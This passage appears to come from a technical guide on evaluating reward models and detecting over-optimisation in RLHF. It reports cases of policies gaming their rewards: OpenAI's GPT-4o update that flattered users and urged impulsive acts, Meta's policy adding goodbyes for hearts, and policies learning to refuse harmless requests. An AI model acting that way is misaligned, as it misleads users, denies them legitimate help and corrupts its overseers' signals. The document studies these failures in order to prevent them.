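Every rule for combining helpfulness and safety depends on the two scores being roughly right. A developer can check the scores before training a policy on them, using a small fraction of the compute of a full run. The usual check is accuracy on labelled pairs, but this predicts the quality of the trained policy only loosely.

### What to measure

Random guessing gives an accuracy of 50% on held-out preference pairs. On 1,000 pairs, an accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of about 2.7 points, so a one-point lead over another model could easily be due to chance. The average also mixes pairs where annotators could barely tell which response was better with pairs where a mistake would matter, so developers should report accuracy for each strength of preference, as Meta did for Llama 2.

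A reward model's measured accuracy also depends on the source of the test responses. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one reward model on responses from a public dataset and another on responses from the policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The first was right on 76.2% of the public pairs but only 58.7% of the policy's pairs. The second was right on 63.0% of the public pairs and 66.0% of the policy's. A public benchmark would favour the first, but during reinforcement learning the reward model scores only the policy's responses. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on public pairs and low accuracy on the policy's own worked poorly for training and tended to cause reward hacking.

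Calibration compares the reward model's confidence with how often it is right. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 1 point means a 73% chance that raters prefer the higher-scoring response. A calibrated model is right on about 73% of the pairs with that lead. To measure the error over all pairs, sort them into bins by predicted probability and compute

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert f_b - p_b \rvert$$

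where bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $n$ pairs, $p_b$ is the average predicted probability and $f_b$ is the share the model got right. ECE stands for expected calibration error. Suppose a model predicts 60% on 600 pairs and is right on 58% of them, and predicts 90% on another 400 and is right on 75%. Its error is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.15, or 0.072, and nearly all of it comes from overconfidence on the pairs that look easy.

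*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) measured this error in reward models on RewardBench 2. Well-calibrated models tended to be accurate, though the link was weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. The paper leaves open whether better calibration produces better policies. Doubling every score raises a predicted preference probability of 73% to 88% without changing accuracy. GRPO cancels the doubling when it divides by the standard deviation. This uniform overconfidence therefore matters mainly when a developer compares a score with a fixed threshold or adds it to another score.

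A test of a safety model should measure both the share of unsafe responses the model misses and the share of safe responses it flags. During training, the fraction of flagged responses that are actually unsafe also depends on how often the policy writes something unsafe. Suppose a model misses 10% of unsafe responses and flags 5% of safe ones. On a test set that is half unsafe, about 95% of the responses it flags are unsafe. If only 2% of the policy's responses are unsafe, then out of 1,000 responses the model flags 18 unsafe ones and 49 safe ones, so most of its penalties fall on safe responses. The test should also count errors on harmless requests that sound dangerous separately.

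### A paired test for bias

One test for length bias pairs each of 200 responses from the policy with a second version that is twice as long but says nothing new. For the letter to the brother, the padded version could make every point twice in different words. A person confirms that the padding adds no information, and the reward model then scores both versions. Most readers would prefer the shorter version, so the padded one should win less than half the time. If the padded version wins 114 or more of the 200 comparisons, the reward model almost certainly favours length, because a fair coin would land heads that often only about 3% of the time.

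The size of the gain also matters, and it is best measured against the spread of rewards within a group. If the rewards for drafts of a letter have a standard deviation of 0.6 and padding adds 0.3 on average, GRPO raises a padded draft's advantage by about half a standard deviation. Rewording alone can change a score, so the test needs a third version, reworded at the original length, as a control.

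The same design works for flattery, by adding an opening compliment, and for formatting, by turning the paragraphs into a list. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people sometimes like lists, so the formatting test also needs human votes. For a judge that compares two responses, the test is to swap their positions and count how many verdicts change.

RM-Bench is a public benchmark that varies the style and length of responses to test whether a reward model still scores the better content higher. In a comparison by Chen and colleagues, a 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model scored 93.8% on the original RewardBench, the highest of any model listed, but 67.3% on RM-Bench. On RM-Bench's mathematics and code it scored 54.7% and 53.2%, close to guessing. Harder tasks may explain part of the drop.

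### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts in six parts. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased requests from real users, so a reward model is less likely to have been trained on them. Except in the Ties part, each prompt has one right response and three wrong ones, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

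| Part | Prompts | Right response | Wrong responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Accurate | Contain errors, often subtle |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Meets a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | Break the constraint |
| Mathematics | 183 | Correct | Incorrect |
| Safety | 450 | Declines | Comply |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question | Answer a slightly different question |
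| Ties | 102 | Any of several correct answers | Incorrect answers |

The Ties part is the most relevant to GRPO. If the prompt is to name a colour of the rainbow, "red" and "green" are equally good answers. A reward model does well if every correct answer outscores every incorrect one, and the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers. A model that fails this test has arbitrary preferences among good answers, and GRPO would magnify them.

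The safety part doesn't test whether a reward model wrongly favours refusing harmless requests. Its prompts come from CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should decline at least in part, such as one for a guide to building a tattoo gun at home. The right response is always the one that doesn't comply, so a reward model that favoured every refusal would get a nearly perfect score. Tanwar and Atanasova's harmlessness-only models might score very well for this reason. A developer should also test the reward model on harmless requests, such as those in XSTest.

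In the 2025 results, Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter model, had the highest average score, 84.1%. It scored 96.7% on safety but 66.3% on precise instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, averaged 79.5% but did better on mathematics (89.8% against 77.6%). Leading models scored about 20 points lower than they had on the first RewardBench.

As of the end of 2026, these figures are best read as a lower bound on what reward models can do, since newer judges have probably exceeded them. Later results are hard to compare with the original table. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for example, omits the Ties part and sets aside 500 prompts for developing its method, so its averages cover a different set of prompts.

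### Judging long reports

A reward model that ranks short chat responses well may struggle with research reports. In *DeepResearch RewardBench*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on 331 sets of reports. Each set has two to four reports on the same question, differing in length by no more than 10%. The reports are mostly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens long. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini scored the reports against rubrics for each task, and reviewers who had or were pursuing PhDs removed sets where they completely disagreed with the result. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

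| Model | Kind | Better of two | Best of three | Full order of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Generative | 81.9 | 91.3 | 70.3 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | Generative | 81.3 | 84.8 | 66.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | Generative | 91.9 | 60.1 | 47.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | Scalar | 68.1 | 66.7 | 47.8 |
| Llama 3.1 reward model (70B) | Scalar | 66.3 | 69.6 | 53.6 |
| Guessing | – | 50.0 | 33.3 | 16.7 |

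Models that did well on either version of RewardBench generally did well on this test, but the scalar models scored far below the large generative judges. With 160 pairs, the margin of error is about 7 points, which is too large to tell which of the two scalar models is better. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score may also be inflated because a closely related model helped produce the labels.

When the generative judges scored each report alone instead of comparing reports, their accuracy on pairs fell by an average of 24.8 points, because they gave most reports an 80 or an 85. Such ties would give a policy no training signal under GRPO. Shuffling the order of the reports in a comparison also changed the judges' accuracy by up to 7 points.

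Liu, Zhong and colleagues examined 52 mistakes by hand. In 63.5% of them, the judge had relied on qualities that the rubric didn't cover. The judges had not seen the rubrics, so a developer could probably avoid many such mistakes by giving the judge written criteria.

### How well accuracy predicts the trained policy

Malik and colleagues compared reward models' benchmark scores with their performance in best-of-16 sampling, where a fixed language model writes 16 responses and the reward model picks one. Across 113 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen responses was 0.87.

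The results were different with reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 base model, with PPO. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The best-of-16 column shows averages over a different set of tests, so scores can be compared only within a column.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
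|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, high score | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Built on Tulu, middling score | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, low score | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, very low score | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Built on Tulu, fitted to other prompts | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

A very low score predicted a bad policy. But reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.7 all led to policies within 1.2 points of each other when they were built on Tulu and fitted to similar prompts. The reward model with the highest benchmark score, which was built on Meta's own fine-tuned version of the same base model, barely improved the policy, although it made the best picks from 16 samples. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to a model from their own policy's family, instead of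 downloading the reward model itself.

Other studies find only a weak link between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the results of training on it. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the best reward models of the time, higher scores on the first RewardBench were correlated with worse policies. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its policy's scores mainly by making responses longer, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length stable. Accuracy on fixed pairs doesn't reveal this difference. *R-Align* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.37 between generative reward models' accuracy on one benchmark and the results of training with them. But the accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, and a strong correlation is unlikely over such a narrow range. A score that also considered the reasons the reward models gave for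 their judgments had a correlation of 0.95 with the training results.

In the broadest test, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*) trained four small policies with each of 13 reward models, three times per combination. They argue that accuracy is a poor guide partly because it counts every wrong ranking as equally harmful. Suppose the policy's letters average a reward of 2.0, and the reward model gives a good letter 1.2 and a worse one 1.5. The ranking is wrong, but both rewards are below average, so training still makes both letters less likely.

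An error in the reward model can even help training. If the policy often writes a mediocre letter and rarely an excellent one, training on an accurate reward first makes the mediocre letter more common, and the policy can get stuck there. Scoring the mediocre letter too low avoids this. Shang and colleagues therefore adjusted the accuracy measure to ignore wrong rankings when every worse response scores below the policy's average. The adjusted measure usually predicted the results better, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They used another reward model in place of human judges, so the exact figures may not hold for human judges.

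Accuracy still matters, because better labels can produce better policies. *CleanRM* (2026) compares safety reward models fitted to noisy labels with ones that correct for the noise. After GRPO with the uncorrected reward model, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen policy scored 0.665 for safety on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. With one of the corrected models, it scored 0.727. More frequent refusals could explain part of the gain.

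### Separating the policy's own responses

Razin and colleagues offer another reason why an accurate reward model can teach badly. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. If a reward model ranks every letter correctly but gives them all nearly the same score, the expected reward hardly changes as the policy improves, so the optimiser has almost no slope to follow. Razin and colleagues measure this with the reward variance: the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts. They prove that the time needed to improve the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

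$$V^{-1/3}$$

where $V$ is the reward variance at the start of training. Cutting the variance to a thousandth makes this minimum time ten times as long.

To test the argument, they trained the Pythia policy with six reward models, which they first put on a common scale. Five were trained in the ordinary way on different mixtures of public responses and the policy's own. The sixth was artificial. It ranked responses exactly as the reward that stood in for human judgment did, so it was perfectly accurate, but it gave them more similar scores. Its variance was 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the others, and the policy improved much more slowly with it. After one pass through the prompts, improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.40 with accuracy, and 0.94 with an average of the two.

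The evidence comes from only six reward models, and much of the argument depends on the artificial one. Among the other five, variance rose with accuracy on the policy's own responses, so their results can't separate the effects of the two. The advantage of high variance was also clearest early in training. Over longer runs, improvement with the less accurate models levelled off sooner, and true quality sometimes declined.

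### What normalisation changes

The controlled experiment used an algorithm called RLOO, which subtracts a baseline from each reward but doesn't divide by the spread of the rewards. GRPO does divide by it, so nearly tied rewards can produce the same advantages as widely spaced ones, as in the earlier example of four letters. The simple form of the argument about variance therefore doesn't hold under GRPO, because a language model would learn as fast from a perfectly accurate reward model whose scores were all shrunk by the same factor as from one with widely spaced scores.

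Exact ties are an exception, because they still produce no update, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes.

A more important version of the argument still holds, because the division also magnifies the reward model's errors, which are the noise in Li and colleagues' analysis. Suppose these errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the true quality of the letters has a standard deviation of 0.5, quality accounts for 96% of the variance in their rewards. If the standard deviation of quality is 0.05, quality accounts for only 20%. Both groups update the policy equally strongly, but most of the second update is noise. So under GRPO, a reward model must separate the policy's responses by more than its own errors, but the absolute size of the gaps doesn't matter. The original argument still applies if a developer leaves out the division.

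There is less direct evidence for GRPO. Razin and colleagues used it in experiments with several policies and public reward models, but not in the controlled comparison. When they used RLOO in those experiments, the best reward model differed between policies. GRPO's normalisation, which divides by the spread of the rewards, shouldn't change that, because the balance of quality and noise depends on which responses the policy writes. Shang and colleagues report similar results with GRPO and RLOO, so normalisation doesn't make accuracy a reliable guide either.

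A developer can estimate the noise in a reward model's scores by scoring several paraphrases of the same response. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 across different responses to a prompt and 0.5 across paraphrases of one response, wording accounts for about 69% of the variance.

### An order of tests

Developers should start with the tests that need the fewest resources. No experiment has established exact limits for these tests, so the limits below are judgments, and developers should set them before seeing the results.

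The first test uses held-out pairs, including several hundred that the current policy wrote and people labelled. The reward model isn't ready to be used for training if its accuracy on the policy's pairs is within the margin of error of 50%, or if its accuracy on pairs in which one response is clearly better is well below the rate at which a second annotator agrees with the first. A safety model also isn't ready if it misses any severe violation that the developer couldn't accept in a released product, or if most of the policy's responses it flags are safe. The remedy in each case is better labels or pairs more like the policy's own writing.

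The bias probes come next. The process should stop if padding or flattery wins significantly more than half of the comparisons, or raises the reward by more than about a quarter of the standard deviation within a group. It should also stop if paraphrasing accounts for more than half of the variance, because most of each update would then depend on wording.

If the reward model passes, developers can sample 16 responses to each of 200 prompts and select the one it scores highest for each prompt. People then compare each selected response with a random one from the same 16, without knowing which is which. If people prefer the reward model's choice in fewer than 114 of the 200 comparisons, developers should stop. Otherwise, they can repeat the test with 64 samples per prompt. If the scores go up but people like the choices less, the reward model is least reliable at the top of its scale, where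 training will push the policy. Reading the winning responses side by side often reveals a shared trick, such as the same opening compliment.

A reward model can choose well from a fixed set of samples and still train a poor policy, as happened with the one built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, so the last test is a short training run of perhaps 100 updates with the real prompts and optimiser. Every 25 updates, people should compare the policy's responses with its responses from before training, and response length and refusals of harmless requests should be recorded. The run should stop if the reward keeps rising while people's preference for the new responses stays flat or falls, or if responses grow longer or refusals become more common without the answers improving. A short run can't rule out over-optimisation later ("When the policy exploits the reward model"), so the human comparisons should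 continue through the full run.

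## When the policy exploits the reward model

Reinforcement learning favours responses with high scores, whether they are good or the reward model overrates them. With the reward model that overrates opening compliments, most differences in score early in training reflect how good the letters are. Later, real improvements are harder to find, but adding a second compliment still raises the score. Reward hacking is raising the reward through such errors instead of writing better responses. Over-optimisation is continuing to train after higher scores stop meaning better responses.

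Random errors alone wouldn't make the letters worse. Suppose the reward is the true quality $q$ plus an independent error $e$, and both are normally distributed. If a letter's reward is $x$ points above average, its expected quality is above average by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}\;x$$

With a standard deviation of 1 for quality and 0.5 for the errors, the fraction is 0.8. A letter that scores 2 points above average is 1.6 points better than average, and one that scores 4 points above is 3.2 points better. The score overstates the improvement, but quality still rises. Quality falls only if the errors get worse on the kinds of letters that training leads the policy to write, such as the ones that open with three compliments, which no rater had compared.

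### Measuring over-optimisation with a gold reward model

Finding the point where quality starts to fall requires measuring true quality throughout training, which would take a very large number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced human judgments with scores from the 6-billion-parameter reward model that Ouyang and colleagues had trained on human comparisons. They treated these scores as the true quality. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90,000 of the pairs to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

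They optimised the proxy score with PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty, and with best-of-n sampling, which selects the response the proxy scores highest out of $n$ and leaves the policy unchanged. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score kept rising, so a developer who saw only the proxy score would have missed the decline.

The researchers measured optimisation by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 for 1,000 samples. They found by trial that two simple formulas fitted the gold score, which they set to zero for the starting policy. The first row of the table gives the formulas, and setting the score or its slope to zero gives the other rows. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive and differ between the two methods.

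| | Best-of-n sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score at distance $d$ | $d(\alpha - \beta d)$ | $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$ |
| Distance at the peak | $\alpha / 2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Gold score at the peak | $\alpha^2 / 4\beta$ | $\beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Distance at which the gain is gone | $\alpha / \beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold very close to the initial policy, because its slope there is infinite.

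Best-of-n sampling seldom goes far past its peak, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2, the peak comes at about 1,400 samples, but losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion. The divergence can grow much faster in reinforcement learning, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced. Without a penalty, it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

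Larger reward models helped a great deal. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was almost the same for reward models of every size, while $\beta$ fell steadily as they grew. If $\alpha$ is 1 and a larger reward model lowers $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4, the gold score peaks at a divergence of 20.1 instead of 7.4, and its peak value rises from 1.36 to 1.79. Gao and colleagues suggest that $\beta$ mostly reflects failures on unfamiliar responses, so larger models seem to extrapolate better.

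More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, although the researchers found no simple formula for the relationship. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons clearly helped, but making four passes over the same ones did not. Policy size had a surprisingly small effect. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion one and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

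The experiment's main weakness is its gold model. The proxies resemble it in design, so they may predict its scores better than they would predict human judgments. The gold model also can't reveal cases where people's labels differ from what they want. Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for a policy that can deliberately manipulate its reward model, which theirs could not.

### What later experiments have added

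Training the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, doesn't avoid the problem and produces a curve of the same shape. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies such methods, using GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results, with half the error of a simple quadratic curve.

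The missing formula for the number of comparisons came four years after the original experiment. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, start from a simplified world in which the quality of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence, the improvement over the starting policy can't exceed

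$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2M)\}}$$

when every compared response could answer every prompt. (Otherwise the limit on the right is lower.) The reason is that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, so the most they can do is help the policy find the best of those. With 3,000 comparisons the ceiling is 4.2 standard deviations, and with 300,000 it is only 5.2.

Real reward models also learn about responses that nobody has compared, which the simplified setting does not allow. Aouad and colleagues therefore tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ accounted for 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for one based on $\sqrt{M}$.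 A curve based on $\log M$ accounted for 99.0%, so the evidence for strongly diminishing returns is firmer than the evidence for the exact formula. The researchers did not train any policies, so their results don't show whether the formula holds for reinforcement learning.

### Falling Codeforces scores at DeepSeek

DeepSeek saw over-optimisation in a full-scale training pipeline. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* plots a run with the helpfulness reward model in which the reward trends upward while performance on programming problems from the competition site Codeforces falls. DeepSeek explains that a policy can learn to write responses that suit the reward model's biases rather than people's preferences, and that this can damage complex reasoning.

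The plot is good evidence that a rising reward can hide a serious loss of ability. It is weaker evidence about the quality of the answers the reward model was scoring. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on non-reasoning questions, and a policy can get worse at programming while its letters and summaries improve. To distinguish this from reward hacking, DeepSeek would have needed human ratings of those answers during the run, and the supplement reports none.

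DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, as *DeepSeek-R1* reports. If each step still used 32 questions, as in the first stage, the policy trained with these rewards on at most 12,800 of the 78,000 general prompts that DeepSeek had collected, or about one in six. DeepSeek left the rest unused, probably because more training on them would have done harm.

### User approval as a reward

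Annotators work from guidelines, while users just react. Their reactions are plentiful and cost nothing, so developers have tried using them as a reward.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

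The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal". This could happen if the rewards were combined in a weighted sum. Suppose the primary reward gives a flattering reply half a point less than a candid one, and the ratings reward gives it one point more. If the two weights add up to 1, the flattering reply scores higher overall once the weight on ratings exceeds one third, even though the primary reward model hasn't changed.

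OpenAI's offline evaluations didn't catch the sycophancy before release, and nobody had told the testers to look for it, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news report from DeepLearning.AI. Some testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but it did well in A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and others the old one, and OpenAI released it. The users in those tests had much the same short-term reactions as the users whose ratings had trained the model, so the tests could hardly have exposed a bias in the ratings. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

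This is a company's diagnosis of an update that changed several things at once. Meta ran a cleaner test with the reward model described earlier, which predicts whether a user will react to a response with a heart. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter policy that differed only in the weight given to that model's score, and compared them on at least a million live prompts each.

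| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The policy learned to say goodbye, and when hearts had the highest weight, it sometimes did so at every turn, even when the user had only typed "ok" or gibberish. Both policies trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the policy trained without them.

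The goodbyes raised the reward model's scores far more than they raised the number of hearts users gave. Users gave hearts to about one message in 1,000, so a 28% rise means about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The same policy wrote about 2,080 extra messages containing "bye" per 100,000. If each of those was twice as likely as an average message to get a heart, they added only about two of the 28. Most of the gain presumably came from the more cheerful tone that Han and colleagues noticed when they read the responses. It is unclear whether the more cheerful model served people better, since its helpfulness score fell and the heart model poorly distinguished true statements from false ones.

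### When the reward favours refusing

A reward can also teach a policy to be unhelpful. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One of their rewards scored only the form of the response and strongly favoured refusals. During training, the smallest model's reward rose while the quality of its responses, as judged by a much larger model, fell. The judge classified 42.6% of the smallest model's responses as reward hacking, and 48.1% when the test questions were ambiguous.

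Larger policies hacked the reward less often, but at 32 billion parameters the rate was still 18.3%, and the judge rated 54.9% of the responses worse than those from before reinforcement learning. A better reward, which also checked for keywords from a reference answer, lowered the hacking rate to 11.9% and the share of worse responses to 26.4%.

Yao and colleagues wrote the biased reward by hand, so their experiment shows how such a bias affects training but not how often learned safety models have it. The policy that Mu and colleagues trained against their first safety reward model refused every safe request, which suggests that learned models can err in the same direction.

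A harsher test compared algorithms using a reward of 5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. The judge classified 48% to 53% of responses as hacking with GRPO, compared with 67% to 68% with RLOO, which doesn't divide rewards by their spread. Although this division magnifies small differences in reward, it also shrinks large ones. If one response in a group of eight contains the phrase, RLOO gives it an advantage of 6 and GRPO gives it about 2.6. This can't be the whole explanation, because DAPO, a variant of GRPO that keeps the division, did as badly as RLOO at the smallest size.

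### Limiting how far the policy moves

The KL penalty is the standard protection, but the evidence for it is mixed. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the policy stop moving sooner, so it worked like ending the run early. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

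*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) gives a better reason to keep the penalty. It compares ordinary training under a KL penalty with a method that drops the reference model and rewards varied output instead. Under the penalty, divergence from the reference model grew at first and then slowed, and training stayed stable. With the other method, the divergence kept growing. A 2.8-billion-parameter policy over-optimised severely at divergences that did no immediate harm to policies with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, so a limit that is safe for one policy may not be safe for another.

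A penalty also does little to stop the policy from exploiting an error when this takes only a small change to its output. Adding "bye" to a message hardly changes the rest of it, and Han and colleagues' policies learned to do so despite a KL penalty.

Early stopping is the simplest remedy, and both DeepSeek's limit and the gold-model curves support it, but it is hard to know when to stop. Aouad and colleagues' formula suggests letting the permitted divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from DeepSeek's 66,000 preference pairs to 660,000 would justify only about a fifth more divergence. But the formula leaves out a constant that depends on the task, so a developer still has to use human ratings to find where quality peaks. Stopping early also gives up whatever the policy could have learned from a better reward model.

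### Correcting the reward model

Fresh labels attack the cause, because they cover the responses that the policy now writes. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If a developer covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds and trains a new reward model on fresh comparisons before each, the final gold score rises by

$$\beta\, d \log k$$

In the earlier example, where $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, the peak is 1.36 at a distance of 2.72. Covering the same distance in two rounds, with a new reward model for the second, would give 2.30. This estimate assumes that distances add up across rounds and that each new reward model is as good as the first, and Gao and colleagues did not test it. Ackermann and colleagues' experiment also suggests that refitting the reward model helps, although much of the gain came from updating the reference model.

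The new labels must also be independent of the old errors. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn that when policies and their judges adapt to each other, they can come to share blind spots instead of removing them.

An ensemble uses several reward models and takes their average or lowest score. Suppose three models give a letter with three compliments 3.0, 2.8 and 0.5, and a plain letter 1.6, 1.5 and 1.4. The letter with compliments has the higher average, 2.1 to 1.5, but the plain letter wins on the lowest score, 1.4 to 0.5, because one model without the bias is enough to bring the other letter's lowest score down. If all three models have learned the bias from the same comparisons, neither rule helps. Aouad and colleagues cite several papers in which ensembles reduced over-optimisation. In the title of one of these, Eisenstein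 and colleagues (2023) conclude that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

Debiasing the data removes an error before the policy can exploit it, but seems to protect against that error only. DeepSeek matched the lengths of preferred and rejected responses, and Han and colleagues made sure their heart model's scores had little to do with length. The average length of Meta's responses changed by only 1% or 2% in training, but the policy exploited the goodbyes instead. In the 2024 experiments on direct training, a correction for length did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

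### Keeping the scores apart

With a weighted sum, the policy can give up helpfulness to get more hearts. Han and colleagues tried several weights and preferred a lower one, which kept most of the helpfulness and caused no obvious hacking. They suggest that a constraint would be better. The policy would earn points for hearts only while its helpfulness score stayed high, so saying goodbye would increase its reward only at the natural end of a conversation.

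They did not test this. Safe RLHF offers some support: Dai and colleagues' constrained policy did better than policies trained with fixed weights, though only in one small model. A constraint also depends on the accuracy of the score it applies to. If the helpfulness model overrates opening compliments, the policy can add compliments to stay above the limit.

Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, go further and watch for hacking during training. Their reward model compares two responses on three dimensions learned from the data, which correspond roughly to helpfulness against wordiness, accuracy against fluency, and safety against directness. The policy writes eight responses to each prompt. The method averages each response's comparisons with the other seven on each dimension, then normalises these averages before adding them up, so that no dimension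 can dominate just because its scores are larger.

The monitor tracks how much of the total variation in the comparison scores comes from each dimension. If $a_i$ is the current share of dimension $i$ and $a_i^0$ its share at the start, the drift is

$$D = \sum_i a_i \log\frac{a_i}{a_i^0}$$

Suppose the three shares start equal and later become 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, which might mean the policy is exploiting the first dimension. The drift is now 0.46. If that exceeds a set threshold, the method lowers the weight on the first dimension, raises the other two and strengthens the KL penalty. At the strongest setting, one correction would change the weights from 1, 1 and 1 to 0.18, 1.41 and 1.41. When the drift subsides, the weights and the penalty gradually return to normal.

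Umer and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in this way, and another with GRPO and an ordinary scalar reward model. The GRPO policy reached its best results early and then got worse. After three passes through the prompts, it scored 41.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 56.5 for the new method, whose responses were also shorter. Most of the difference came from having several dimensions, because the same method with only one scored 44.2. The monitor's corrections mattered more as training went on. Switching them off lowered the score by 3.7 points after three passes and by 8.7 after five.

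These results come from a single starting model, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The monitor is also limited because it measures how unevenly the dimensions vary, not whether the responses are good. A policy may vary more in one dimension than another for legitimate reasons. When the researchers set the threshold very low, the corrections did more harm than good. If none of the dimensions represents flattery, the monitor won't detect it.

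### Signs to watch during training

The clearest sign of exploitation is a reward that keeps rising while human ratings don't, as in the short trial run described earlier. This check works only if the raters judge something other than what the reward measures. Hearts went up in Meta's test and A/B results looked good at OpenAI, but both tests measured much the same kind of approval as the reward.

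Raters will find problems faster if they start with the responses whose scores have risen. Yao and colleagues took the cases in which the trained policy earned a higher reward than the starting policy, and measured how many were failures. If failures are more common in these cases than among all responses, training is rewarding them. A developer could do the same by picking the 200 prompts with the largest gains in reward and asking people to compare the old and new responses without knowing which is which.

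Response length is easy to track. In Umer and colleagues' comparison, policies trained with two older methods on the multi-dimensional reward model grew to between 2,400 and 3,200 tokens per response, while their length-adjusted win rates stayed at 36% to 39%. But steady length is only weak evidence that a policy isn't exploiting the reward model, as the goodbyes showed. It also helps to count the phrases and openings that have become much more common since training began, and the share of responses that end with a question.

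Developers should count refusals of harmless prompts separately, as in the over-refusal tests described earlier. Many identical short refusals are a particular warning sign, because a policy that has found a high-reward formula tends to use it whatever the question.

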